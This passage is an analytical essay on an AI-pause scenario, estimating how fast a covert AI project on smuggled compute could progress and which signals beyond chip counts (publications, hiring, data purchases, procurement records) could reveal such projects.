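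Half a million H100-equivalents would be a tiny share of the world's compute in 2029 but a large amount by present standards. At 40% of their full rate, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. Scale-dependent methods would therefore work for the hidden project at the scale of today's frontier, and would put it at a disadvantage only against the much larger runs that open laboratories could do by then. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, the project would also draw about a gigawatt. More efficient chips would reduce that, but the power draw helps explain why members of the AI Futures Project think a project of this size would very likely be caught.

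### Why the AI Futures Project expects hidden projects to be slow

The scenario estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce an AI capable of giving its owner a decisive advantage, because compute drives progress and the project would have very little of it. Open laboratories would devote about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents to AI research and development, or 200 times the hidden project's entire stock. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the scenario, also said in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

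*Plan A* tries to get most further progress from larger training runs and discourages the search for better methods, because algorithms spread to hidden projects and compute doesn't. Where companies do improve their methods, the scenario favours improvements that are hard to copy, such as large libraries of training tasks or methods that need scale. This turns step 1 into a policy. If most gains come from methods that need enormous training runs, a hidden project that learns those methods still won't have the compute to use them.

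Some readers asked why a hidden project would need ten years for research that open laboratories were about a year from finishing when the pause began. If research speed were proportional to compute, a project with 1/200 of the compute would need 200 years to do one year's work, so the ten-year estimate assumes that researchers can make up for most of the shortage. The economic models did not establish how much of it they could make up for. If AI researchers could substitute well for experiments, the hidden project might need much less than ten years.

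Publication is another weak point because it shares breakthroughs with everyone, including covert projects that inspectors haven't found. *Plan A* requires laboratories to publish their research so that each side can see what the other is doing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes the scenario's example of a Chinese company that finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. Everyone quickly learns of the result, which the scenario acknowledges would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The two presidents argue and eventually agree to ban the technique, but the idea is already public.

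A more basic objection from critics of the scenario is that researchers working with small models might discover a method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run, or even be trained, on modest hardware. Thousands of groups could then use it, and watching large clusters would be pointless. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such deals become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. It expects ordinary progress in chips and algorithms to lead there eventually, and gives this as a reason to finish the plan within a few decades.

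One reply is that about 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on scale, but that figure describes past gains in pre-training, which a single eight-chip machine could have realised. It does not cover a kind of method that nobody has invented. The failure of academics to find such a method so far is better evidence, but it reflects searches by people, and AI systems now do a growing share of the searching.

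Even if governments knew about a new method, they might not agree on what it meant. In an exchange below the essay, its author compares AI with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar stations can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. The equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts arguing over whether a launch had probably taken place. Counting chips is more like using radar, but a rise in the count is not the event a government most needs to detect.

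### Signs other than compute

Published research is the most obvious source for some of the information that compute monitoring misses, and it could have given early notice of both V3 and o1. Readers who know the field can judge which ideas are likely to work at a larger scale, and their government can test those ideas on its own chips. This is probably the cheapest way to reduce uncertainty about methods, but it works poorly against a laboratory that has stopped publishing. A productive group's sudden silence is worth investigating, but it isn't conclusive, because companies also stop publishing for ordinary commercial reasons.

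Hiring gives some idea of what a laboratory intends to do. A company that recruits specialists in low-precision arithmetic or reinforcement learning probably plans to work in those areas, and several well-known researchers moving to an obscure institute would be a stronger sign of its plans. Job advertisements are public, but they describe areas of work and rarely mention results. A state programme could also hide its hiring by recruiting through a university or an existing company.

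Data purchases may be more revealing, because they reflect a part of algorithmic progress that chip counts miss. Developers now spend heavily on expert-written examples and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A large order for problems in chemistry or network security, for example, would show where a developer expected its next model to improve. A developer that generates its data with its own models would leave less evidence of this kind.

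Governments also leave paper records of what they want to buy. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. It concludes that the military is buying advanced American chips, as well as AI models that were trained on American compute or distilled from American models. Satellites could not have detected the purchases of models. However, the documents cover only what the military was willing to advertise, so they would presumably omit any programme important enough to hide.

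Each of these signs is ambiguous on its own, and connecting them takes analysts who understand machine learning. The signs are most useful when combined with a chip count. If a laboratory with 50,000 chips starts hiring in a new area, buys a large amount of specialised data and stops publishing on the subject, an observer has reason to think that something has changed and already knows from the chip count the largest training run that could follow.
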